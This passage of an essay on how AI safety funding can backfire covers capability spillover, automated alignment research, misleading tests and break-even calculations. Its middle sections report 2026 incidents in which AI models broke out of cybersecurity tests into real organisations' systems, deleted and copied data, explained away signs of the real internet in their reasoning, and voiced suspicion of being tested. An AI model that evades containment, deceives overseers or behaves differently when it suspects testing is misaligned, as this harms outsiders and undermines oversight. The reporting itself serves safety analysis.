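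Funders are bad at rewarding restraint in all these kinds of work. Jan Kulveit, whose research group in Prague studies how AI systems interact, recalled a retreat in early 2023 where the group discussed ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts. These seemed like easy ways to improve capabilities, so the group wrote nothing about them and went back to theory. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, although its funding recovered in 2026. He thinks a group that pursued the ideas would have become larger and better known. Funders probably can't do much better, because any applicant can claim to have suppressed a brilliant idea.

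### Automating alignment research

Safety research may speed up AI most directly when researchers try to have AI systems do the work, because AI that can do alignment research can probably do capabilities research too. However, if these systems did safety research well, they would undermine Soares's model, because systems that thought ten times as fast as people could get through a 25-year chain of research in two and a half years.

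The effect of automating research depends on whether it speeds up capabilities or alignment research more. Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away at the present pace, and the longest chain of alignment work has eight years left. If automation makes both ten times as fast, dangerous AI arrives in one year and the alignment work finishes in 0.8 years, which is still in time. If it makes capabilities research ten times as fast but alignment research only four times as fast, the alignment work takes two years and finishes a year too late. If the chain had twelve years left at the present pace, speeding up both equally would never let it finish in time.

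Automated research will probably advance capabilities more than alignment. An AI system can try a thousand ways to make training cheaper and keep whichever scores best. Much of alignment has no such score, because nobody can easily check whether an argument about a future system's motives is correct. Marks, who supports automating alignment research, agrees that AI speeds up work much more when the results can be checked. He sees this as a reason to study how people can supervise tasks that are hard to score.

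His plan is to develop AI in successive generations. Each one must be capable enough to help make the next one safe, but must not seize power or sabotage the work. Ngo objects that nobody can reliably tell how close a system is to seizing power, so a company could keep believing the plan was working until it failed. He also thinks that if such a programme had existed a few years earlier, it could easily have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, making them much more capable. The post *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* lists building automated alignment researchers among the strategies likely to repeat earlier mistakes.

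Other people in the thread thought the danger depended on how ambitious the project was. One said that Anthropic's written plans concerned fairly simple alignment tasks, which is much less ambitious than handing the whole problem to AI. Another argued that automation could let researchers without a large institution behind them test unusual ideas cheaply. Someone who expects AI to eventually do most of the alignment work also has less reason to mind a more capable model, since it should be a better alignment researcher too.

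For a donor, the most important distinction is probably between using AI and improving it. A small group that pays to use an existing model to check a thousand transcripts for signs of deception adds almost nothing to capabilities. A group that trains a model to design and run experiments, or publishes the software that lets it do so, is building something that any developer could use for its own research, even if the group intended it for alignment work.

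Researchers should be able to test how general such a tool is before releasing it. They could give it to some people working on alignment and others working on ordinary machine learning problems, and compare each group with similar people who don't have it. If the tool halves the time needed for both kinds of problem, it is a general research tool, whatever its designers intended. If it halves the time for alignment problems but saves only a tenth on the others, its designers have a much better case for releasing it.

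## How technical safety research can mislead, arm or injure

A safety project can do harm even if it doesn't speed up AI development. It may lead people to trust a system too much, attackers may learn from what it publishes, and its experiments may hurt outsiders. Accidents that hurt outsiders were mostly hypothetical until 2026, when AI models broke into real organisations' computers while researchers were testing how dangerous the models were.

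### Making a system just safe enough to release

Some critics argue that safety research can do harm even when it works as intended. A developer releases a system once the risk of catastrophe falls below the level it will tolerate. That level is probably too high for everyone else, because the developer keeps much of the profit while other people, including future generations, would bear most of the losses. Research that brings the risk just under the developer's limit can therefore lead to a release that should not have happened.

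Suppose a developer would gain 10 units from releasing a system and lose 100 in a catastrophe, so it will release the system only if the risk of catastrophe is below 10%. Society would gain 50 units from the release and lose 5,000 in a catastrophe, so it benefits only if the risk is below 1%. At first the risk is 15%, and the developer holds the system back. A safety team then cuts the risk to 8%, and the developer releases it. Society gains 50 units but takes on an expected loss of 400, so the safety work has left it 350 units worse off in expectation.

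| Risk before the research | Risk after it | Released without the research? | Released with it? | Effect on society (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 12% | No | No | 0 |
| 15% | 8% | No | Yes | −350 |
| 15% | 0.5% | No | Yes | +25 |
| 9% | 8% | Yes | Yes | +50 |

The argument fails if the developer would release the system anyway. At a 15% risk, society would then be 700 units worse off than with no release, and the research halves that loss. The project therefore leaves society 350 units better off if the developer would have released the system anyway, and 350 units worse off if it would have held back. A funder who accepts these numbers should fund the research whenever the developer is more likely than not to release regardless. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause for cases where it lacks a clear lead, which suggests that this will often be the case.

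A developer that holds back will also keep working to reduce the risk. If its own staff would have got the risk down to 9% a year later, the outside research makes the eventual release slightly safer, and the only harm is that it comes a year earlier. A legal limit of 1% would remove the problem if somebody could measure the risk that precisely and enforce the limit.

How much a safety fix helps depends largely on how AI systems fail. If failures get worse gradually as systems improve, a fix for a weak system should make a stronger one somewhat safer too. But a system might behave well until it passes some level of ability and then fail in a new way. Earlier fixes would then have made weak systems profitable, and the profits would have funded stronger ones, without preventing the new failure. Any developer that reaches AGI will probably have seen few serious accidents before then, which could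 lead it to underestimate the danger.

A more extreme version of the argument is that nobody can control AGI at all, so safety teams inside companies mainly reassure investors, regulators and new recruits. Defenders reply that a method may only need to work long enough for AI systems to help with the next part of the problem. They also point out that a good team can make its company look less safe by finding out what its models can do. The second reply seems right to me when the measurement is honest, but it doesn't apply to a test that always produces reassuring results.

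### Tests that reassured people wrongly

Unlike the developer in the example, who knows the risk exactly, a real developer relies on tests and may release a system with a 15% risk believing the risk is 8%. Some tests mislead because they mostly track capability, and others because they never create the conditions in which a system misbehaves.

Anthropic discovered a gap of this kind in 2026, after its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. It admitted in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. The checks had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution. When Anthropic built one afterwards, its Mythos 5 model did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, such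 as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. The software running the exercise is designed to provoke misbehaviour, which probably raises all three figures. Anthropic also found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, so the missing warning doesn't prove that releasing Mythos 5 was a mistake.

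Sam Marks counted models' written reasoning among the benefits of earlier safety work because people can monitor it, but in the Mythos 5 incidents that reasoning misled them. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and in July Anthropic largely accepted this and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, Anthropic had rerun parts of the record with altered evidence and concluded that the model had been explaining away signs that it was on the real internet. A new automated monitor that reads models' reasoning would also have missed the incident, because it treated the same claims as true.

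Anthropic's latest models seem to follow rules much better than Mythos 5, but it is hard to know how much better. In November, Anthropic published Siren, a test that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened environments. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misused resources outside its permitted environment in 25.8% of scenarios, while the latest models did so in 0.6% to 1.6%. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that in 43% to 67% of scenarios, the latest models also mentioned that they might be being tested. The researchers don't know whether this suspicion or the models' training explains their caution.

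The models' voiced suspicion of being tested can't easily explain all of the improvement. Even if a model had both the highest misbehavior rate and the highest rate of voiced suspicion, and misbehaved only in the third of scenarios where it voiced none, its rate in those scenarios would be about 5%, still far below 25.8%. But a model may suspect a test without saying so, and reading its reasoning can't settle whether it does.

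### Published results that help an attacker

Researchers who test whether a model could help somebody make a weapon need questions that a weapon-maker would want answered. A complete set with correct answers could teach a person how to make one, or train another model to help. When the Center for AI Safety and its partners published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy in 2024, a set of more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, they asked about knowledge close to the dangerous kind and removed questions they judged too sensitive. This made the set safer to publish, but a high score became weaker evidence that a model could help with a real weapon.

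Research on getting past a model's safeguards raises a similar difficulty. When a company runs a model on its own computers, researchers often report a weakness before publishing so that the company can fix it, but no company can fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

The harm also depends on what an attacker could have found elsewhere. A well-organised collection of public facts may not help an expert but may still save a beginner months of searching.

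Some groups therefore review results before publishing them. The researchers write down who could misuse a result and what it would add to public knowledge, and an outside expert, such as a virologist, checks their answers. If the danger seems real, the group can leave out details, share the full version only with vetted people, wait until companies have fixed the weakness, or publish nothing. When in doubt, it makes sense to start with the more restrictive option, because a group can't recall a result once it has published it.

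Much of the downside of reviewing results before release comes from false alarms. If, for example, 10 of every 1,000 results are dangerous, and reviewers catch eight of them but also hold back 5% of the harmless ones, they withhold about 50 harmless results to stop eight dangerous ones, or roughly six for each. That is well worth doing if a dangerous result could help start a pandemic, but not if it could only help somebody write more convincing spam. People who understand both AI and pathogens are also scarce, and each reviewer is one more person who knows the dangerous result.

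Secrecy also makes research harder to check. In November 2026 METR used Anthropic's internal data to report on how quickly the company was improving its models, and Anthropic removed much of the detail before publication. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. He accepted that leaving them out made METR's work harder to check.

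Both reasons may be sincere. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and once a passage is redacted, readers can't tell whether it was dangerous or just embarrassing. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that the redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, but METR still said that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

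### The testing accidents of 2026

Testers find out what a model could do for a hacker by asking it to break into an invented target, usually with the public version's filters switched off. This is safe only if the model can't harm anyone outside the exercise. The OpenAI models that escaped from a test in July carried out what METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes as a multi-day hack of Hugging Face. The company later recovered about 17,600 of the models' actions, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*.

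The news led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it disclosed that in six of them its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that supplied the exercises. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Another model's malicious software ran on 15 systems, and the model then entered more systems at one of the affected companies. A third model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

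This account was incomplete. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In September it also reported that the model in the database case had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which the July disclosure had not mentioned. Rep. Casar's office complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not fully answered whether the first three incidents were the only ones. METR agreed to investigate all four independently, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* makes clear that its November report was separate.

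Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Martin's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026) reported that the firm declined at the time to say whether the fault had affected any other clients. Irregular later wrote in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its customers' disclosures all went back to one faulty exercise, and that incidents had occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. This explanation seems incomplete, since Anthropic's first three incidents arose in three different exercises.

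The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own accident the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19, in nine of its 43 runs. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, because real attackers have it. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human reviewer rejected it. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admits that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

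The activity began on 25 July. Security staff noticed it on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. AISI now plans to monitor such tests as they run, to allow internet access only where staff can justify it, and to check that each task has a legitimate solution.

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of a problem. During the pause, it built a monitor, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also set new security requirements for contractors. The commentary in SC Media argues that testing contracts should cover faults discovered months later, so that customers can find out whether their runs used the faulty setup.

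### Do small projects run the same risk?

Most small grantees do much less dangerous work. A team that studies the inside of a small model, or checks transcripts for signs of deception, has almost no way to injure an outsider. Many others use public models with the filters on. The risk is greater for a group that tests autonomous agents with internet access, particularly if it uses an open-weight model, whose safeguards anyone can remove. Such a group may have nobody watching its network, and even AISI, with a security team, took up to three days to notice.

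The chance of an accident depends far more on how a test is set up than on the size of the project. If 1 run in 10,000 causes an accident, a project with 50 runs has about a 0.5% chance of at least one. At AISI's rate of 10 in 122, the chance is about 99%. (This assumes independent runs, and AISI's weren't entirely independent because some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind.) AISI's rate comes from a hard challenge with open internet access and very capable models, so few small projects will come close to it, but funders can't assume a project is safe because its budget is small.

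The closest evidence from a non-profit comes from METR, which depends on donations. METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders during its tests. That is encouraging, though a first scan can miss something, as Anthropic's did. Earlier in the year, attackers stole a key to METR's paid access to public models and, two months later, probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it then spent more on security. If a grant for testing powerful models leaves out security, it covers only part of the cost.

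The accidents of 2026 were tiny compared with what funders of AGI safety fear most. The known damage consists of stolen credentials and data, some deleted records, and a lot of cleanup work. With eight billion people alive, a project that raised the chance of human extinction by one in a million would cause 8,000 deaths in expectation. A research result that leads a developer to release the wrong system could easily do more harm than all of these accidents together, though nobody may ever be able to trace the harm back to it.

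The accidents also taught people a good deal. Anthropic added the missing exercise to its tests, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents, for which METR's president prepared *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). Testers don't deserve credit for all of this, because they could have learned much of it in a properly sealed environment, and the organisations whose systems the models entered had never agreed to take part.

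The accidents in 2026 did little damage, but later ones could do more. Anthropic found no sign that its models had pursued goals of their own or tried to evade oversight, and human reviewers caught the worst of what AISI's agents attempted. A more capable model with the same freedom might get past those reviewers and cause a catastrophe during a test of whether it could.

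## How the two risk profiles compare

In *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* (2022), Oliver Habryka wrote that marginal bad alignment research had less downside than marginal policy advocacy, and that he was more confident that at least some alignment research would work. ("Marginal" refers to the next project a fund might add.) He called himself probably the Long Term Future Fund's greatest sceptic of policy work. Asya Bergal said he had been the main evaluator for almost none of its policy grants, so this was his own view more than the fund's.

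The former employee of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) agrees with part of this, although he wants donors to spend far more on advocacy. He wrote that research usually risks only wasted effort, while advocacy can backfire by making AI a partisan issue or locking in a flawed law. But he was comparing advocacy with governance research, so the difference in risk he describes is within governance. Bergal's higher bar for contact with policymakers also applies to only some governance work.

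Critics of alignment research answer that its spillover has already been large. Richard Ngo's history of the first chatbots is the fullest version of this argument, but Habryka makes it too. In early 2023 comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought AGI closer by 8 to 16 weeks, several times Paul Christiano's estimate. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to training with human feedback (RLHF).

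Habryka's two judgements are compatible because the one from 2022 is about bad alignment research, while the other is about RLHF, which did what its inventors wanted. Spillover comes mostly from technical work that succeeds, since a training method that doesn't work doesn't speed anything up. Advocates can do harm when they fail, by making a bad impression or causing a partisan fight, and also when they get a mistaken law passed. Policy engagement is therefore the greater risk for a funder who can't tell strong applicants from weak ones, while training methods are the greater risk for a funder whose applicants are all excellent.

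Other people think a funder's caution should depend on what a grantee is in a position to do, rather than on whether the work is governance or technical. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued this soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023. Within governance, the commenter saw a large upside in safety standards and controls on computing power if they were specific, achievable and verifiable, and a large downside in broad campaigns to slow AI down with vague demands. By the same reasoning, a technical team with powerful models and an internet connection calls for more caution than a theorist with a whiteboard.

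Whether governance or technical work looks riskier on average can depend on the mix of projects in each category. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the expected harm is 1 unit for a governance research project, 50 for a large election campaign, 1 for a technical theory project and 30 for a new training method. With equal numbers of each, governance projects average 25.5 units and technical ones 15.5. If nine-tenths of the governance projects are research, the governance average falls to 5.9, and technical work looks riskier even though the expected harm of each project is the same. Funders may disagree partly because they have different mixes in mind.

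### How likely, how large and how soon

Most technical projects probably do no noticeable harm. In one online debate, a defender of safety research argued that most of it helps on some plausible views and does no harm on any of them. One example was studying what happens to an AI system if a cosmic ray flips a bit in its memory. The defender, who admitted a conflict of interest, suspected that far more governance projects than technical ones help on some views and hurt on others. The opponent thought nearly all technical work was like that too, because reducing one risk can increase another. They agreed that both sorts of project exist, but neither had a way to count them.

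Luke Muehlhauser's experience supports the defender on governance. He once wrote that whenever he examined an AI-related project, he found it nearly as likely to do net harm as net good, so he mostly funded work such as training people and building knowledge. If 55% of the projects that have any effect do good, the other 45% do harm. But most advocates never change a law, so the chance that a given campaign does this kind of harm is much lower than 45%.

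The worst outcomes of governance and technical projects are probably about equally bad. A government that controls the only AGI project might never give up power. A company might release a catastrophic system because researchers had made it look safe. Technical success can also concentrate power, through what *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls the bad principal problem. If the person or organisation controlling an AI system wants to misuse it, alignment research that makes the system follow their wishes more reliably helps them do so.

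Some people also worry about a near miss, in which researchers give an AI system almost the right goals. A system indifferent to people might kill them, but one that cares about them in a distorted way might keep them alive in terrible conditions. OpenAI once made a sign error that trained a version of GPT-2 to produce text that people had rated badly. Sceptics ask for a realistic example that doesn't depend on such a simple mistake, and without one it is hard to give near misses much weight. But if they are a real danger, alignment research could lead to outcomes worse than extinction.

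Harm from governance work also tends to appear sooner than harm from technical work. SB 1047 went from introduction to veto in under eight months, and Carrick Flynn's campaign took even less time. Christiano began working on RLHF at OpenAI in 2017, ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and any catastrophe it hastened is still in the future. Campaign donors can therefore stop after a public failure, while funders of training methods may support a whole research programme before learning anything about its effect. This advantage is smaller for policies such as export controls, whose worst effects may take a decade to appear.

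### What people can undo

Legislators can limit the harm from a flawed law without repealing it, although many funders assume that political mistakes are harder to reverse than technical ones. Congress rarely repeals federal laws outright, and the former CAIP employee puts the historical average at less than one full repeal per two-year Congress. But legislators can amend or postpone a law, as the EU did with its AI Act, or include a sunset clause, which makes the law expire unless they renew it. If a flawed law adds 0.05 percentage points of catastrophic risk a year and lasts six years, the total added risk is 0.3 points. A two-year sunset clause would limit that to 0.1 points if legislators let the law lapse.

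A law can expire under a sunset clause, but researchers can't recall a published method, and nobody can recover the time lost when AGI moves closer. Spillover is therefore harder to reverse than most political harm, though perhaps not a lasting partisan divide. It isn't necessarily the greater danger, because permanently losing one day could easily matter less than ten years of a bad law.

The damage that policy engagement does to other people's projects is easier to see than the damage from technical work. Bergal thought that badly run policy projects hurt the rest of the field, whereas most people ignore a weak technical paper. But technical work can harm governance too. Habryka feared that ChatGPT would draw Microsoft and Google into a race, and that regulation would be much harder to pass once both companies were committed to AI. Another commenter expected regulation to become easier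 to pass, because large companies often like rules that burden smaller competitors and because a wave of startling products would alarm the public. Each was partly right, since Google later fought SB 1047 and public concern about AI also rose.

Technical researchers also share a reputation. Sam Marks understood Ngo to be saying that even useful work lends credibility to the "AI safety" label, which other people can then use to justify speeding up AI. Any good project probably lends its field some credibility, so this is a weak reason to reject one, but it does make technical researchers less independent of one another than Habryka's comparison might suggest.

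### Do funders notice political harm more?

Funders may overrate the harm that advocates do because they see more of it. When a bill fails, it fails in public, reporters name its supporters, and its opponents say who was to blame. If a technical paper on honesty in chatbots brought AGI a week closer, nobody would report it.

Suppose advocacy and technical research have each done 100 units of harm, and funders trace 60% of the political harm from advocacy to particular projects but only 5% of the spillover from research. They will know of 60 units from advocacy and 5 from research, and may conclude that advocacy is twelve times as dangerous. They could correct for this if they knew the two detection rates, but nobody does. Funders therefore have reason to distrust counts of known cases, but they can't conclude from this that spillover is the larger harm.

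It also applies to only part of politics. Elections and bills are public, but bad impressions left in private meetings rarely come to light. Habryka took the secrecy around policy grants as some evidence that such work is adversarial, and counted it against policy projects in general. Research papers have dates and names on them, so some spillover is easier to trace than a bad impression. RLHF is probably the most discussed example of harm in AI safety. Funders are therefore likely to overrate public fights compared with ordinary spillover, and to underrate harm done in private meetings.

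Funders' backgrounds are another possible source of bias. In 2022, a commenter pointed out that all four managers listed on the LTFF's website had computer science degrees and no policy experience. The list was out of date, as the fund had already added Rebecca Kagan, who had worked in federal agencies, think tanks and campaigns. Another manager, whose background was in forecasting, replied that he was no keener on forecasting grants than his colleagues were. The former CAIP employee later estimated that major funders employ four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts. This imbalance could explain some of their caution, but people can also judge work in their own field more harshly.

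Vivid stories can also mislead. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a reply to a comment about the risks of public advocacy accepted that those risks exist but objected that the comment relied on an exaggerated scenario for much of its persuasiveness. The reply then told an equally gloomy story about technical work, in which researchers make steady progress on interpretability and on supervising AI systems, but too slowly to prevent a disaster, and may speed up the race by drawing talented people into building more powerful AI. Neither story gives a probability, so they can't show which kind of work is riskier.

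A fairer test would give both kinds of project the same scrutiny. An evaluator could randomly pick 50 technical and 50 governance grants that are at least five years old, and spend 20 hours tracing each grant's effects. The evaluator would check whether AI companies had used the technical results, and interview the officials and aides whom the governance grantees had met, promising them anonymity. The evaluator would still miss a lot, but the result wouldn't depend on which failures had already been in the news.

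### "It would have happened anyway"

Governance advocates and alignment researchers both defend their work by saying that the outcome would have been the same without them. Advocates say that AI would have become partisan anyway, and researchers say that somebody else would have found the method. Investors make the same argument. Jaan Tallinn, asked about his early investment in Anthropic, said the company could have raised the same amount just as easily without him. Any of them may be right, but a funder has to apply the same standard to all of them.

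In both politics and research, harm that would have happened anyway would usually have happened later. A project that brings it forward therefore does some damage, though less than it first appears. If a campaign splits the parties over AI in 2026, and they would have split in 2028 regardless, legislators lose two years in which they might have passed a law together.

The benefits of safety research should also be discounted for what would have happened anyway. Christiano expects the incidental capability gains from this research to be a small part of total progress, because few people do it and they aren't trying to speed AI up. A critic replied that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, his work on it made no difference, good or bad. That is slightly overstated, since having a safety method a year earlier may help even if it was inevitable. Habryka recalled some researchers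 telling him both that RLHF wouldn't matter much commercially and that it would probably not happen without them. Both claims could be true, but researchers who make the second can't also excuse RLHF's commercial effect by saying it would have happened anyway.

Advocates can be inconsistent in the same way. The former CAIP employee gave his group some credit for better press coverage of AI safety organisations, but suggested that polarisation might grow whatever advocates did. Both could be true, since a small group might influence a few reporters without influencing the political parties. But he would need evidence for that difference, just as a researcher would need evidence that only the harmful part of a result was inevitable.

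Christiano thought his dispute with Habryka came from a general disagreement about history. He tends to explain events by fundamentals, such as how capable the models are, while he thinks Habryka gives chance a larger role. Someone who believes in fundamentals should discount spillover heavily, but should also doubt that one clumsy advocate can turn Congress against AI safety. Someone who thinks small events matter a great deal should worry about both. Anyone who believes that RLHF was inevitable but that a single bad meeting in Washington could doom a bill needs to explain why the two cases differ.

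Christiano also objected that if people assigned large effects to every influence on AI investment, the effects would add up to far more than the variation they were meant to explain. He later qualified this, since independent effects partly cancel. If a hundred independent causes each push investment up or down by $10 billion, the typical total swing is about $100 billion (the square root of 100, times $10 billion), not $1 trillion. Each cause can therefore have a $10 billion effect without contradiction. Similarly, a cause of political polarisation isn't negligible just because there are ninety-nine others.

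The evidence sometimes justifies different discounts for harm that would have happened anyway. Thousands of engineers might rediscover a simple training method, while a treaty may depend on one negotiator. But a funder should ask both kinds of grantee who else would have done the same thing, roughly when, and what that person or group was already doing at the time. An applicant who can't answer hasn't shown that the harm was inevitable.

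### A break-even calculation

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates of real projects. Suppose a technical project brings AGI forward by one day, and each lost month adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. The project then adds 0.1 ÷ 30, or about 0.0033 points. A governance project has a 1% chance of causing a political setback that costs 0.3 points, so it adds 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 points. (A setback might cost this much if a good law would cut the risk by three points and the setback lowered its chance of passing from 40% to 30%.)

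The technical project does slightly more expected harm, but a small change in any of the four inputs reverses the ranking.

| Input | Starting value | The governance project becomes riskier if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Time by which AGI comes closer | 1 day | below 0.9 days |
| Added risk per lost month | 0.1 points | below 0.09 points |
| Chance of a political setback | 1% | above 1.1% |
| Cost of the setback | 0.3 points | above 0.33 points |

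Nobody knows any of these inputs to within 10%, and some could be wrong by a factor of ten. The figure of one day is probably too high for ordinary research. If one project in 42 brought AGI forward by six weeks and the other 41 had no effect, the average would be one day. Few people would claim that one safety project in 42 has had that large an effect.

The figure is much too low for RLHF itself. Half of Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks is 4 to 8 weeks, which adds 0.09 to 0.19 points of risk. A political project would do as much expected harm if it had a 31% to 62% chance of causing a 0.3-point setback. If Christiano's guess of a few days for his own work means three days, that work adds 0.01 points, and a political project would match it with about a 3% chance of causing the same setback. A large election campaign with a 10% chance of causing that setback would add 0.03 points, as much as nine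 days of lost time.

The risk added by a lost month is just as uncertain. One writer thinks a well-timed five-year pause could halve the risk of catastrophe. If the initial risk were 20%, each of those 60 months would reduce it by about 0.17 percentage points on average. An opponent of a pause wrote that a ten-point reduction from five years of delay would make a pause worth seriously considering, but doubted that delay would help that much. A well-timed pause would come when researchers had dangerous systems to study, so a month lost at another stage may matter much less.

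Bringing AGI closer might even do good if it would otherwise take a very long time to arrive. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* estimates that the future is worth 30% to 50% more if AGI arrives after a medium wait than after a short one, and 55% to 90% more than if it arrives after a long one. An early arrival raises the danger of extreme concentration of power, and a late one gives authoritarian governments such as China's more influence. But according to the same analysis, longer timelines would give people more scope to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, which is a reason against speeding AGI up. The analysis also compares whole scenarios, so it is little help in estimating the effect of moving AGI by one month.

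Applying the counterfactual defence to only one side can matter more than all of this. Suppose the one day and the 1% are what remain after an 80% discount for what would have happened anyway. Before the discount, they were five days and 5%, which add 0.017 and 0.015 points. With the same discount on both sides, the two harms are nearly equal. But a funder who discounts only the research compares 0.0033 with 0.015 and finds governance 4.5 times as harmful, while one who discounts only governance compares 0.017 with 0.003 and finds the research more than five times as harmful.

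Grant size matters too. If the technical project costs $250,000 and the governance project costs $1 million, the funder could support four such technical projects instead of the governance project. Their combined expected harm would be about 0.013 points, more than four times that of the governance project. This calculation also leaves out the good the projects might do. A funder should prefer a project that adds 0.003 points of risk and removes 0.1 to one that adds nothing and removes 0.01.

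### The harms by kind of project

The three positions agree more than they seem to once the projects are separated by type. The safest work is research on the governance side and theory on the technical side, as Habryka and the former CAIP employee would expect. The most worrying spillovers come from election spending, which can affect party politics, and from work on training methods, which can speed up AI development. Testing powerful AI agents fits neither group because the risk of accidents depends mainly on security.

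The strength of evidence in the table refers to whether such projects have caused the harm named, not how large that harm could become. For example, the evidence for spillover from training methods is strong, although estimates of the spillover's size range from days to months.

| Kind of project | Main harm | Can people reverse it? | Evidence that it has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance research | Policymakers adopt a mistaken recommendation | Easily before adoption, slowly afterwards | Weak |
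| Advising policymakers | A bad impression that hurts other advocates | Probably within a few years | Weak, because meetings are private |
| Campaigning for a law | A flawed law, or stronger opposition to later bills | Delay is easier than repeal | Mixed |
| Protest | Legislators associate moderate groups with radical ones | Unknown | Weak and disputed |
| Election spending | AI safety becomes one party's issue | Perhaps not for decades | Moderate that AI safety looks more partisan, weak on the cause |
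| Funding or seeking promises from AI companies | Money or credibility for a company that later changes course | Hardly, once the company has grown | Moderate that companies changed course, weak on the resulting harm |
| Theory | A rare insight that makes AI more powerful | Not after publication, but researchers can withhold it | Weak |
| Interpretability | Developers use the findings to design better models | Not after publication | Weak, with a few examples |
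| Testing powerful models | False assurance, or an accident that harms outsiders | Often, if somebody notices in time | Strong for small accidents, moderate for false assurance |
| Training methods | More useful and profitable AI, and an earlier AGI | No | Strong that it happened, weak on its size |
| Tools that automate research | Capabilities research speeds up more than alignment research | Not after release | Weak, mostly forecasts |

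## How funders can screen a single proposal

An election campaign may be riskier on average than a policy paper, but a funder still has to judge each proposal individually. Funders have explained how they do this mainly in response to complaints.

### The bars that funders set

In *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal set a much higher bar for projects that dealt with policymakers, but she didn't rule them out. She could recall three grants to such projects in the previous year, two of which were new. She also set a higher bar for organisations than for other projects, because an organisation tends to continue even after its funder has decided it isn't worth funding. The people in policy she consulted on borderline grants disagreed surprisingly often about which projects were good, so the advice she got depended heavily on whom she asked.

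When it was unclear whether a policy goal would do good or harm, Luke Muehlhauser at Open Philanthropy favoured research that might settle the question. This makes sense for questions that people can answer in a few years, such as how much AI development leaves a country after it tightens its rules. It helps less with questions like how China will behave in 2040 if it has its own advanced chips.

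By 2025 Open Philanthropy was also citing an organisation's tax status as a reason for caution. When it turned down CAIP, it wrote that it had an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) organisations, American non-profits that can lobby freely but whose donors get no tax deduction. It cited heightened sensitivities, the tax treatment, and that several groups were now doing good work with too few donors to support them all.

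The LTFF closed the following year. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its departing head, Caleb Parikh, wrote that he had increasingly based what he would consider funding on what the host charity could handle. Proposals therefore had to meet a legal standard in addition to any concern about harm to the world. He added that policy-related grants remain in scope for the successor fund and that the charity is trying to make them easier. The new fund's announcement, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, covers both technical safety and governance and sets no separate bar for policy. The fund promises money that is "tolerant of failure", usually in grants below $150,000.

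Up to three-quarters of the LTFF's remaining money was to go mainly through a new platform that Oliver Habryka started in 2026. Evaluators on the platform rank projects, and each donor decides how much money to entrust to each evaluator. Habryka was once the LTFF's greatest sceptic of policy work, but his platform accepts 501(c)(4) groups, according to his announcement, *Lightcone Commons*. It also gives evaluators and donors no way to block one another's grants.

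The Survival and Flourishing Fund has twelve evaluators for the main part of its 2026 round. They normally consider a proposal only after it has won an early "Speculation Grant" from someone chosen by Jaan Tallinn or an adviser. More than 95% of the applications the fund evaluated in past rounds had one.

Smaller funders' formal barriers to policy work therefore seem lower than in 2022, while the largest funder still had a high bar for lobbying groups in 2025. But written rules are a weak guide to decisions, because an evaluator who distrusts advocacy can rank it last without any rule. The only good test for such a bias would be to compare how often funders fund similar policy and technical proposals.

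### One enthusiast or one veto

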